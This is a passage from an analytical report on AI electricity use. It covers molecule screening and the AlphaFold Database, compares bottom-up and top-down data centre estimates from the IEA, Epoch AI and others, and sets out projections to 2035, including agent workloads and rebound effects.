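| Share passed on | Filter | Slower model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no filter) | 0 | 5,556 MWh | 5,556 MWh |
| 10% | 28 MWh | 556 MWh | 583 MWh |
| 1% | 28 MWh | 56 MWh | 83 MWh |
| 0.1% | 28 MWh | 6 MWh | 33 MWh |

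Passing only 1% of molecules through the filter cuts energy use by a factor of 67. Below that percentage, the filter accounts for a growing share of the energy used, so stricter selection saves little. It also increases the risk of discarding a good molecule, because fast methods are less accurate.

A generator can avoid scoring most of the library. Passaro and colleagues used one to search 76 billion molecules that a supplier could make to order. The generator learned from Boltz-2's scores which kinds of molecule to propose, and needed 117,000 scores. At 20 seconds each, these would use 0.65 MWh, while scoring all 76 billion molecules would use 422 GWh. In the same study, a conventional screen of 460,160 molecules would have used 2.6 MWh.

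### One database for many users

The AlphaFold Database lets researchers reuse predicted structures instead of computing them again. Version 6 held 241 million structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*. Computing them all would take about 3 GWh with ColabFold, at 12 Wh each, 1.1 GWh with the accelerated OpenFold, and 140 GWh with the original AlphaFold software. These totals are rough because the 20 test proteins may not be typical of the database. Didi and colleagues put the number of sequences attempted at 350 million, which would raise the ColabFold estimate to 4.3 GWh.

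EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* reports over 3.4 million users, so 3 GWh comes to about 0.9 kWh per user. The database saves energy if the average user would otherwise have predicted more than 71 structures with ColabFold, or more than one or two with the original software. Many users would probably have predicted fewer than 71, or none. But downloading a structure takes very little computing, so the energy per user falls as more people use the database.

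Updates need only a fraction of the original computation. Version 6 kept 175 million structures from version 4 unchanged and added or changed 66 million. At 12 Wh each, those 66 million would take 0.8 GWh.

The database's recent expansion to protein pairs was less efficient because most predictions were not good enough to publish as individual entries. In *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, Han, Tsenkov and colleagues predicted about 23.4 million pairs of identical proteins and kept 1.75 million with high confidence, or one in 13. Of 7.6 million pairs of different proteins, only about 57,000 met the same standard, or one in 134. The energy used per useful structure was therefore much higher than the energy used per prediction. NVIDIA's *How to Accelerate Protein Structure Prediction at Proteome-Scale* notes that selecting pairs with stronger prior evidence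 of contact could have reduced the number of predictions, but the team wanted broad coverage.

EMBL states that recreating the new data would take around 17 million GPU-hours, or 17 GWh. If that covers all 31 million pairs, each would take about 33 GPU-minutes. NVIDIA estimates that its fast version of Boltz-2 uses 21 Wh per pair, which would come to 0.65 GWh for the same number of pairs. The two figures are for different models and software, and the higher one may be what outsiders would need rather than what the project used. Han and colleagues reduced the computing needed by running one version of the model instead of five and reusing the database searches for single proteins.

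### When deployment overtakes research

The table compares several uses with the 2.4 GWh allowance for research. It applies the same allowance to Boltz-2 because the energy used to develop that model is unknown.

| Use | Deployment energy | Compared with research |
|---|---|---|
| One screen of 460,160 molecules | 2.6 MWh | 0.1% |
| Ten million molecules | 56 MWh | 2% |
| One billion molecules, filtered to 1% | 83 MWh | 3% |
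| AlphaFold Database, with ColabFold | 3 GWh | 125% |
| One billion molecules, no filter | 5.6 GWh | 230% |

A company that develops its own model and scores ten million molecules a year would take 43 years to reach the break-even point. For an open model such as Boltz-2, deployment includes use by every laboratory, and about 940 screens of the smaller size in total would reach that point. One unfiltered screen of a billion molecules would pass it before the screen was half finished.

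The allowance for research is a guess. If research took only ten OpenFold runs, or 240 MWh, the filtered screen would still use less energy than that, but the database would use 12 times as much.

### Drug companies' computing clusters

Several drug companies have bought computing clusters for AI and made competing claims about their size. *Why Big Pharma is chasing the industry's most-powerful supercomputer* (Pecci, 2026) describes three of these clusters. In October 2025, Eli Lilly announced what it called the most powerful supercomputer owned and operated by a drug company. Roche claimed the industry's largest announced "hybrid-cloud AI factory" in March 2026, and Bristol Myers Squibb claimed the most powerful Nvidia infrastructure with a single owner in life sciences that July. These claims use different categories, so they can't be used to rank the clusters by energy use.

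An estimate can start from the number of chips. Bristol Myers Squibb's new cluster has eight of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to *Pharma group BMS doubles down on AI for research* (Davison, 2026). The article calls them "NVL772", apparently a misprint for NVL72, a rack with 72 chips, so the cluster would have 576. The IEA gives 130 kW for a rack of the previous generation, Blackwell. At that power and a PUE of 1.2, the cluster would draw 1.25 MW and use 11 GWh in a year at full load. If a Vera Rubin rack draws 200 kW, the total would be 17 GWh. In other companies' clusters, every 1,000 Blackwell chips would use about 19 GWh a year, assuming 130 kW per rack and the same PUE and load.

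The lower estimate for Bristol Myers Squibb is 9% of the 123 GWh language model run, and would be enough to score two billion molecules without a filter. But molecule models probably account for only part of the load. BNN Bloomberg's *Bristol Myers buys Nvidia’s latest AI computing system for drug research* (2026) reports that the company will use the system across drug discovery and development, and Pecci writes that the company is also betting on AI agents.

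Most of this work would count as deployment in the break-even calculation, even though the company calls it research, because its purpose is to find drugs.

### Published footprints of computational biology

Biologists' standard tool for estimating the carbon footprint of their computing is the online calculator introduced in *Green Algorithms* (2021). It combines running time, processors, memory, the data centre's overhead and the carbon intensity of the local electricity. Users can also multiply the result by the number of times they repeated the calculation, so that the estimate includes failed attempts and searches for good settings.

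*The Carbon Footprint of Bioinformatics* (2022) applied the calculator to common tasks, including genetic studies and molecular simulations. Upgrading one genetics program cut its footprint by 73%, while moving from an average data centre to a more efficient one saved about 34%. Using more processors in parallel could increase the footprint even when it shortened the running time. Requesting more memory than a program needed could substantially increase emissions.

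Published energy figures for drug discovery need checking. A table in *Quantum mechanics in drug design* (2025) lists 180 kWh for a conventional physics-based comparison of how strongly molecules bind and 720 kWh for one with quantum corrections. The review's text gives 1,512 kWh for a typical quantum-corrected calculation, more than twice the figure in the table. All three figures assume 360 watts per GPU, so they appear to leave out most of the server.

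### Simulation and laboratory work

The usual physics-based alternative to a scoring model is free-energy perturbation (FEP), which simulates how atoms move to calculate how strongly a molecule binds. Drug Discovery and Development reports that one simulation takes 6 to 24 hours, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT releases breakthrough protein-binding affinity model* also reports up to a day on a GPU. At 1 kW, a simulation would use 6 to 24 kWh per molecule, or 1,100 to 4,300 times the energy of scoring a molecule in 20 seconds.

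This saves energy when a chemist would otherwise have simulated the same molecules. Passaro and colleagues found that Boltz-2 approached the accuracy of FEP on public tests, so it could replace some simulations. But simulating their whole library of 460,160 molecules would have used 2.8 to 11 GWh, and FEP is too slow and expensive to use on that scale, so most of the scores were additional computing. The team also simulated 40 molecules to check the results, including ten random ones for comparison. At 6 to 24 hours each, these simulations would have used 240 to 960 kWh, about as much as the generator's 117,000 scores.

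Scoring could also reduce laboratory testing. In a benchmark based on real laboratory screens, the top 0.5% of molecules in Boltz-2's ranking contained 18.4 times as many active ones as a random selection of the same size. At that rate, a laboratory with a library of 460,160 molecules could test the top 2,300 and expect to find as many active ones as in about 42,000 chosen at random. This would avoid about 40,000 tests if the laboratory would otherwise have run them.

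The benefit may be smaller in practice. Boltz-2's predictions correlated reasonably well with the measurements on three of eight private datasets from the drug company Recursion, but poorly on the other five. A misleading ranking could lead chemists to make and test the wrong molecules.

Structure prediction also assists laboratory work without replacing it. Jumper and colleagues report that experimenters use AlphaFold to interpret their measurements of protein shapes. Han and colleagues consider it infeasible to determine the structure of every protein pair by experiment, so most of their 31 million predictions did not replace experiments that anyone would have run.

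None of these studies measured the energy saved in laboratories. For example, a laboratory that draws 50 kW for ventilation and equipment uses 36.5 MWh in a month, enough to score 6.6 million molecules. If better predictions let it finish a project a month early and shut down for that month, the electricity saved could offset that used by a large screen. If the chemists start another project instead, the laboratory uses as much electricity as before and the screen adds to the total, although each project takes less energy. Cheaper predictions could also lead to more testing. Boltz-2 co-creator Gabriele Corso told R&D World that the cost and time of precise binding measurements typically limit how many molecules and proteins researchers can test.

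## Checking estimates against total data centre electricity use

An estimate that adds up the energy used for each prompt, car or molecule can be wrong by a factor of ten without looking wrong. Comparing it with a top-down estimate, which starts from total electricity, chips or power capacity, can reveal the error. If a calculation implies that one chatbot uses more electricity than all the world's AI data centres, at least one of its inputs must be wrong. Smaller mismatches are harder to interpret because the totals are also estimates and may not cover the same equipment.

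### Current totals

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) attributes 155 TWh of this to AI-focused data centres, which house many servers with accelerators, using the IEA's data. In the table, world consumption comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* and its growth from the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

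| | Electricity in 2025 | Share of world consumption | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | 155 TWh | 0.5% | 50% |
| Other data centres | 330 TWh | 1.2% | about 6% |
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 1.7% | 17% |
| World, all uses | 28,600 TWh | 100% | 3% |

The 6% follows from the other figures. Data centres used about 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused ones accounted for about 52 TWh of the increase. Our World in Data gives data centres' share as 1.5% instead of 1.7% because it divides by all the electricity generated, some of which never reaches customers.

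In the United States, data centres use about 5% of electricity, and AI-focused ones probably use around 2%, according to Our World in Data. Ostrovsky puts AI at "a few percent" of American consumption, compared with 12% for air conditioning and 8% for lighting.

Ostrovsky also estimates that AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, comparable to New York state's peak demand. Dividing the IEA's 155 TWh by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 17.7 gigawatts for 2025, and another year of 50% growth would raise that to about 27. The two estimates agree, although "tens of gigawatts" is too vague for a strict test.

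The IEA projects that emissions from data centres will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which means they are currently about 175 million tonnes a year. That current figure implies a carbon intensity of about 360 grams per kilowatt-hour, close to the American average. If AI-focused centres have the same intensity as the rest, they cause about 56 million tonnes a year. Ostrovsky cites an earlier IEA report that put all data centres at less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

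The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 does not appear to revise the 2025 total. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports a forecast of about 1,000 TWh by the end of the decade, double the current level. This implies a current level of about 500 TWh, which matches 485 TWh after rounding. The new forecast may likewise be the IEA's earlier 950 TWh, rounded.

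The new *Outlook* also covers construction. According to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese news report, the IEA now monitors 93 large AI data centres by satellite and has found a tenfold increase in capacity in two years. That increase must refer to the monitored sites, since total data centre electricity use rose by only 17% in 2025.

### Counting servers

Most data centre owners do not publish their electricity use, so the IEA starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. Adding each year's shipments and subtracting retired machines gives the number in use. The rest of the calculation can be written as:

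energy = servers in use × average power × 8,760 hours ÷ servers' share of the electricity

Suppose a country has 10 million servers that draw 500 watts on average. They use 43.8 TWh a year. If servers account for 60% of a data centre's electricity, the IEA's average, the data centres use 73 TWh in total. Shipment records do not show when owners switch off old servers. If owners keep them longer than the model assumes and 12 million are running, the total is 88 TWh.

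Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government laboratory, uses this method for the United States. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes the LBNL report as the best technical baseline for American demand, though sensitive to assumptions about shipments and how heavily companies use their machines. Mytton calls the method bottom-up because it adds up equipment. It is still top-down compared with an estimate that adds up prompts, because it covers every server, whatever its workload.

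Mytton compares three estimates of American data centre electricity use:

| Source | Year | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBNL | 2023 | 176 TWh | Equipment shipments |
| IEA | 2024 | 183 TWh | LBNL's method, extended to the world |
| EPRI, a US electricity research institute | 2024 | 177–192 TWh | Existing and announced data centres |

The agreement between LBNL and the IEA is weaker evidence than it seems, since both use the same method and would share any error in it. EPRI's estimate is a better check because it starts from buildings instead of servers. The difference between 176 and 183 TWh is a poor measure of growth because the figures come from different models.

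Good estimates were even scarcer in the past. In 2022, Mytton reviewed 258 estimates of data centre energy use from 46 publications and found only two reliable sources, one of which was LBNL.

Companies' own reports provide a partial check. The IEA estimates that Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 27% of the world's data centre total of 415 TWh. But it had to infer Amazon's consumption from water demand figures, so even this part of the total is not based entirely on reported electricity use.

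### Counting AI chips and power capacity

An estimate for AI alone can start from accelerators instead of all servers. Alex de Vries-Gao does this by multiplying chip shipments by power per chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a simple example. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026. At about 870 watts each, including each chip's share of the other computing equipment, they would draw 1.2 gigawatts. Running at that power all year with a PUE of 1.2, they would use nearly 13 TWh.

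Chip counts in "H100 equivalents" are easy to misuse because they measure computing speed rather than power. One of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips counts as 2.53 H100s but draws only 1.44 times as much power as one H100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Multiplying 13 million by an H100's 1,453 watts gives 18.9 gigawatts, but using the mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI and Anthropic gives about 13.8 gigawatts.

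At a PUE of 1.2, 13.8 gigawatts of chips would use 145 TWh in a year at full load. This is close to the IEA's 155 TWh for AI-focused centres, but the match is partly a coincidence. The calculation assumes a full year of use for many chips that arrived during 2025 and some that had not yet been installed, but it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves.

Counting accelerators also misses AI work on ordinary processors (CPUs). An agent that searches files, runs programs and calls other tools uses CPUs between its calls to the model. Mytton quotes Amazon as saying that such work is "driving massive CPU demand".

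A third approach starts from the power capacity that companies disclose. OpenAI has said it used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely refer to IT power, the maximum draw of the computing equipment without cooling. If they referred to whole buildings, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly few.

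Spending data support the capacity figure for 2025. Epoch AI used OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion to calculate a capacity of 1.64 million H100 equivalents at the end of the year, compared with 1.74 million from the power figures. The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate from spending is about 30% higher than the estimate from power.

Anthropic's capacity is less certain because the main figure comes from a competitor. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips could explain part of the gap. So could growth late in the year, which would raise capacity in December without adding much to the year's spending.

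Capacity figures ignore idle time, and adding them together can also count the same capacity twice, because a cloud company and the AI developer that rents its servers may both report it.

### Why the Energy Institute's total is 60% higher

The Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes a yearly review of world energy, puts data centre consumption at 788 TWh in 2025, 303 TWh more than the IEA's estimate. Its figures come from S&P Global. Our World in Data attributes most of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which the Energy Institute includes and the IEA does not.

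Our World in Data estimates that mining uses 150 to 200 TWh and says that this would explain almost two thirds of the difference. That is true only at the upper end of the range, as 150 TWh would explain half. Without mining, the Energy Institute's total would be 588 to 638 TWh, still 21% to 32% above the IEA's.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the methods. S&P Global estimates how much capacity data centres have installed and how much of it they use, and the result is sensitive to the second estimate. If data centres had 80 gigawatts of capacity, they would use 420 TWh a year at an average load of 60% and 561 TWh at 80%. Neither organisation explains its method in enough detail to show whose total is more accurate.

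The two sources agree more closely on growth. Between 2020 and 2025, consumption rose by 92% in the Energy Institute's figures and by 80% in the IEA's. Either series can be used to calculate a trend, but combining them can distort it. Consumption would appear to have nearly tripled if the 2020 figure came from the IEA (270 TWh) and the 2025 figure from the Energy Institute (788 TWh).

### What data centre totals leave out

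Most data centre electricity goes to services other than AI, such as email, video streaming, online banking and maps, so using 485 TWh as AI's consumption would overstate it by roughly a factor of three. The 155 TWh for AI-focused centres is a better figure, but it excludes any AI work done in other data centres, such as a small face recognition model running on ordinary servers. It also includes the electricity that AI-focused centres use to store data and run conventional software.

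No data centre total includes the computers in cars, cameras or phones. At present, this omission is probably small. The earlier estimates were at most 0.25 TWh a year for robotaxis and recent Teslas, 0.03 TWh for unlocking five billion phones, and 0.9 TWh for cameras if 1% of a billion ran face recognition. But if all billion cameras ran face recognition, they would use 88 TWh a year, and a billion self-driving cars would use 307 TWh. Together, that is more than 80% of what data centres use.

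Data centre totals therefore cannot set an upper limit on an estimate for cars or cameras, although they are useful for comparing scale. They can set a limit for a chatbot. For example, if a billion people each gave ChatGPT one coding task a day, at 150 Wh per task, the tasks would use 55 TWh a year. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of equipment, running without idle time at a PUE of 1.2, could use at most 20 TWh a year, so OpenAI could not have served that many tasks with its capacity at the end of 2025.

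The totals also do not separate research from deployment. Our World in Data considers it likely that inference dominates AI's electricity demand, and in a footnote compares the 0.31 TWh used to train Grok 4 with the 155 TWh used by all AI-focused data centres. The resulting 0.2% is weak evidence about research as a whole, because it covers only the final training run of one company's model and leaves out experiments. If Grok 4's research stage used four to ten times as much electricity as that run, its share would be 0.8% to 2%, and many other developers were also training models that year.

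### Reconciling OpenAI's capacity with its prompts

OpenAI has disclosed enough to compare a bottom-up estimate with a top-down one. The calculation below assumes that its capacity grew steadily during 2025.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average capacity | (0.6 + 1.9) ÷ 2 | 1.25 GW |
| Energy at full load | 1.25 GW × 8,760 hours | 11 TWh |
| ChatGPT prompts | 2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh × 365 days | 0.31 TWh |
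| Prompts as a share of full load | 0.31 ÷ 11 | 2.8% |

The number of prompts is well supported. The IEA cites a report of 2.5 billion a day in mid-2025, and the study based on OpenAI's records found 2.6 billion a day in July. Altman's figure for the energy ChatGPT uses per prompt is less certain. If it covers only accelerators and the full energy per prompt is 0.6 Wh, the prompts would use 0.55 TWh a year, still only 5% of the energy at full load.

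The 11 TWh estimate also needs adjusting. At the 70% load typical of busy servers and a PUE of 1.2, OpenAI would have used 9.2 TWh. If capacity had grown by a constant percentage instead of a constant amount, average capacity would have been 1.13 gigawatts and the adjusted total 8.3 TWh. None of these changes comes close to closing the gap.

Research and training probably account for most of the 9.2 TWh. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 74% of its computing budget on them. Applying that share gives 6.8 TWh for research and training and 2.4 TWh for inference. ChatGPT prompts at 0.34 Wh each would account for 0.3 TWh of the inference, leaving about 2.1 TWh unexplained. The split between research and inference is rough because it relies on spending from the year before.

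Requests that need more computing could account for much of the remainder. The table uses the central values from Bahi's database to show how many requests of each type would use 1 TWh in a year.

| Type of request | Energy each | Number per day to use 1 TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 8.1 billion |
| Image | 1.2 Wh | 2.3 billion |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 580 million |
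| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 22 million |
| Coding agent task | 150 Wh | 18 million |

Images are unlikely to explain much, because nearly every ChatGPT prompt would have to produce one to use 1 TWh. Reasoning could contribute more, but nearly a quarter of all prompts would have to get long reasoning answers to use that much. Far smaller numbers of videos or agent tasks would use the same amount. OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to tell these explanations apart.

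Another possible source of demand is business customers' software, which can send requests directly to OpenAI's models. The count of ChatGPT prompts excludes these requests. Microsoft's use of the models in its own products probably does not help explain the gap, because Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's capacity figures exclude it.

Some of the capacity must also have been idle. OpenAI keeps spare servers. It also tripled its capacity in 2025 and may have spent part of the year installing and testing new machines. If the average load was 50% instead of 70%, the company used 6.6 TWh. With the same spending split, that leaves 1.4 TWh of inference electricity unexplained instead of 2.1 TWh.

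Dividing OpenAI's total energy use at full load, 11 TWh, by the number of prompts gives 12 Wh per prompt, 35 times Altman's figure. This does not show that his figure is wrong. The total also includes energy used for research, agents, business customers and idle machines, so sending one more short message would not add 12 Wh.

The same gap appears worldwide. The IEA calculates that 10 billion AI queries a day, at a generous average of 1 Wh each, would use about 3.6 TWh a year. That is only 2.4% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The IEA concludes that most of the planned capacity must be for other work, such as training, video, agents and business services.

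### Where demand is concentrated

In some places, data centres' share of electricity use is far from the world average. Our World in Data reports that data centres use 1.6% of Europe's electricity but more than 20% of Ireland's and more than a quarter of Virginia's. The United States has about half of the world's data centre capacity, according to the IEA, and nearly half of that is in five regional clusters.

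A one-gigawatt data centre running at full load would use only 0.03% of the world's electricity, but that is the same amount as 830,000 American households use. The power plants, power lines and transformers that serve its region have to supply it. The IEA examined 21 very large AI sites in the United States and found that 19 were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Once complete, many of them will draw far more power than the neighbouring city.

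Applications for grid connections exceed current demand, but they are a poor measure of future use because developers may apply in several places for one project or abandon a project before building it. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026, while the state's highest demand on record is 85 gigawatts. Grid operators still have to study the applications and decide what to build. In Alberta, Canada, requests reached 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand, and the operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 gigawatts.

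A new data centre's effect on electricity prices depends on whether the region has spare capacity. If it does, the data centre can lower everyone's rates by spreading the cost of existing power lines over more sales. If it does not, somebody has to pay for new lines and power plants. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 LBNL study that found lower average retail prices in states where demand had grown. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

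Wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centre construction. Some observers instead blame the grid operator's forecasts. They point out that prices rose much less in Texas, where data centre demand also grew but the market relies less on forecasts.

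A national average can also hide local air pollution. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers that found a spike in nitrogen dioxide in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's data centre after the company installed gas turbines. Nitrogen dioxide can aggravate respiratory disease.

### Two readings of the totals

One reading of these figures is that AI uses little electricity and that people need not worry about their own chatbot use. Our World in Data compares chatbot queries with average electricity consumption in the European Union, which is about 17,000 Wh per person per day including industry. It would take 425 queries with the longest possible input, at 40 Wh each, to use that much. AI-focused data centres use about 0.5% of the world's electricity. The same article estimates that AI accounts for 0.1% to 0.2% of primary energy, which also includes fuel for transport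 and heating.

This reading is sound for ordinary chat. Someone who sends 20 messages a day at 0.34 Wh each uses 2.5 kWh a year, about as much as an average American household uses in two hours. The reading is less reliable for people who use agents heavily. Hausfather's coding agent used an estimated 170 kWh in eight weeks, or about 3 kWh a day, a tenth of what an average American household uses. Although that estimate is very uncertain, comparisons based on short prompts do not apply to this kind of use.

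The opposing view is that averages and world shares distract from the real problems. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, a rate that would double it in about 20 months. Such fast growth matters to a grid operator even when the starting share is small, because a new power line can take many years to build. People near a cluster of data centres also bear its effects on prices and air quality, whatever AI's share of world consumption is.

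The two readings mostly concern different decisions. A person deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question can rely on energy per prompt, but a government deciding whether to approve a data centre needs to know the site's expected load, its power supply and the state of the local grid. The readings conflict when companies or commentators argue that AI's total demand is small because one prompt uses little energy. That argument fails because, based on OpenAI's figures, short ChatGPT messages probably account for only a few percent of the company's electricity use.

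Gaps in company disclosure make it difficult to determine how much electricity data centres use in total, or what drives that use. Google, for example, has published the energy used by a median Gemini prompt, and Alphabet reports its total energy use. But 10 billion such prompts a day would use only 0.9 TWh a year, about 2% of Alphabet's 44 TWh in 2025. To explain the rest, Google would have to report how much electricity goes to training, AI in search and advertising, video generation, cloud customers and services that do not use AI.

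## Projecting future energy use and emissions

A projection takes a current total, such as the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025, and multiplies it by the expected changes in energy per task, the number of tasks and the mix of light and heavy tasks. Errors in these three estimates also multiply, so if each is double the true value, the projection is eight times too high.

### A worked case

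For a service with only simple tasks at the start, the calculation is:

new total ÷ old total = e × n × (1 − s + r × s)

Here e is the change in energy per task, n the change in the number of tasks, s the share of tasks that moves to agents, and r the energy of an agent task divided by the energy of a simple task.

Suppose energy per task falls to a tenth (e = 0.1), the number of tasks triples (n = 3), and an agent task uses 1,000 times as much energy as a simple one.

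| Share of tasks done by agents | New total compared with the old |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 times |
| 0.1% | 0.6 times |
| 0.23% | the same |
| 1% | 3.3 times |
| 5% | 15 times |

Total energy rises once agents handle more than 0.23% of tasks, or about one in 430. This threshold would be 2.4% if an agent task used only 100 times as much energy as a simple one, and 0.02% if only simple tasks became more efficient. If agents already handled 0.1% of tasks at the start, total energy would exceed its starting level only once their share passed 0.57%.

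The factor of 1,000 comes from the IEA, which gives 0.05 Wh for a text answer from a medium-sized model and 50 Wh for the same model working as an agent with reasoning turned on. The IEA calculated the agent figure for a task with four to six calls to the model and offers it only as an order of magnitude.

### How fast energy per task is falling

The IEA found that energy per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, a figure that combines several kinds of improvement. On the software side, research cited by the IEA shows that the computing needed for a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Leading AI chips have improved their performance per watt by 30% to 40% a year over the past decade. The world's average PUE fell from 1.43 in 2023 to 1.38 in 2025, a gain of less than 2% a year.

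Together these improvements would cut energy per task by a factor of about four a year. The remaining factor of 2.5 would have to come from better ways of running models, such as larger batches, reuse of stored results, lower-precision arithmetic and fuller use of each chip. Google's 33-fold reduction in a year included gains of this kind. But an operator cannot repeat some of them, since batching saves little more energy once a server's batches are full.

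A tenfold yearly fall in energy per task is a poor assumption for a long projection. Over five years it would compound to a factor of 100,000. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. To use that much despite the fall, they would have to do 300,000 times as much work, measured in tasks of constant difficulty. With a fourfold yearly fall, their work would still have to grow about 3,000-fold, or about fivefold every year.

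Hardware efficiency is already improving more slowly, according to the IEA, and better cooling can save little more electricity. Lowering the average PUE from 1.38 to the 1.21 that the IEA projects for 2035 would cut data centres' electricity use by 12%. Mytton notes that companies saved much of their electricity in the 2010s by moving work from inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centres. The major AI developers started in such data centres, so they cannot make the same saving.

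### How fast use is growing

No comprehensive statistics on AI use exist, so the IEA relies on figures from major model providers. These providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

These figures allow a rough breakdown of the growth in electricity use. If energy per task fell tenfold and the number of users tripled, those two changes alone would have reduced electricity use to 0.3 times its earlier level. It instead rose to 1.5 times the earlier level, so more tasks per user, heavier tasks and more training would together account for a fivefold increase. If energy per task fell only fourfold, they would account for a twofold increase. In the worked case, moving 0.4% of tasks to agents would be enough to produce the fivefold increase.

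Agents also weaken the link between the number of users and the number of tasks. A person can read only so many chatbot replies in a day, but an agent can keep working when nobody is waiting for an answer. Projections that multiply users by a fixed number of prompts will miss the growth in tasks per user.

### Rebound

Rebound is the extra use that follows when a service becomes cheaper or more efficient, and it offsets part or all of the saving. Measuring it requires an estimate of how much people would have used the service without the improvement:

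rebound = 1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving

Suppose a service uses 100 GWh a year and its developer halves the energy per task. Without that change, demand would have grown by 20% and the service would have used 120 GWh, so the expected saving is 60 GWh. If demand actually grows by 60%, the service uses 80 GWh and saves only 40 GWh. The rebound, which is the share of the expected saving lost to extra demand, is then 33%. Attributing all the growth to efficiency would overstate the rebound as 60%. A rebound above 100%, often called the Jevons paradox, would mean that the service used more energy than it would have without the improvement. In this example, that would require demand to grow by more than 140%.

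The IEA cites the Jevons paradox as one reason AI's electricity use keeps growing, since efficiency lowers costs and attracts more users. The argument is strongest for agents, because few customers would have paid the prices of a few years ago for a task that takes dozens of calls to a large model. Efficiency also affects price more in AI than in many other services, provided it saves chip time. At the rental prices used earlier, electricity is 4% to 8% of the cost of an H100 hour. Better cooling that halved electricity use would cut the cost by 2% to 4%, while software that halved the chip time per task would halve the cost.

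But growth that follows a fall in cost may have other causes. Models also became more capable, and companies added them to products that people already used. Free chatbot users pay nothing per message, so making replies cheaper to produce does not change their price. The IEA does not estimate how much less people would have used AI without the efficiency gains. Mytton more carefully says only that cheaper inference will increase total usage "if demand is elastic", meaning that use responds strongly to price.

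A rise in the number of computing tasks does not prove that rebound wiped out the energy saved by efficiency. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that data centre workloads nearly tripled between 2015 and 2019 while power demand stayed roughly flat. If most of the new work would have arrived without the efficiency gains, those gains kept electricity use from nearly tripling, and the rebound was small.

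Rebound probably explains part of AI's growth, but nobody has measured how much. Projecting total energy use does not require that number, because a forecast of AI use already includes any tasks that lower prices encourage. Adding a separate rebound factor would count those tasks twice. The number is needed to estimate how much electricity a particular efficiency measure would save.

### The IEA's projections

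The IEA's central projection, the Base Case, has data centres using about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. The IEA gives three other cases, all starting from 485 TWh in 2025:

| Case | Main assumption | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Stronger AI adoption, and suppliers overcome shortages | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| Base | Central view of demand, investment and shortages | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
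| High Efficiency | Base Case demand, with more efficient models and equipment | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment and local delays | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

The IEA's highest case is 21% above its lowest in 2030 and 74% above it in 2035. The IEA calls the 2035 figures exploratory, and the industry forecasts of server shipments used in its model cover only about five years. In the Base Case, growth slows from 14% a year before 2030 to less than 5% a year afterwards, although the IEA expects supply shortages to ease by then. It acknowledges that use after 2030 could be higher than projected.

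AI-focused data centres account for about two thirds of the growth in data-centre electricity use to 2030, rising from 155 to 465 TWh. But all data centres together account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that world consumption will rise by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027. At the Base Case growth rate, data centres would add about 150 TWh of that, or 7%.

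Other forecasters expect similar growth. Tanner and colleagues report a Deloitte forecast of 1,065 TWh for 2030 and a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres' power capacity will rise by 160% to 165% between 2023 and 2030. The IEA's capacity figures rise by 172% over the same period. Forecasts for the United States vary much more. Mytton lists forecasts of 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 from LBNL and 383 to 793 TWh in 2030 from EPRI, compared with the IEA's 426 TWh in 2030. He doubts the upper ends of these ranges because companies have a strong incentive to cut their energy costs.

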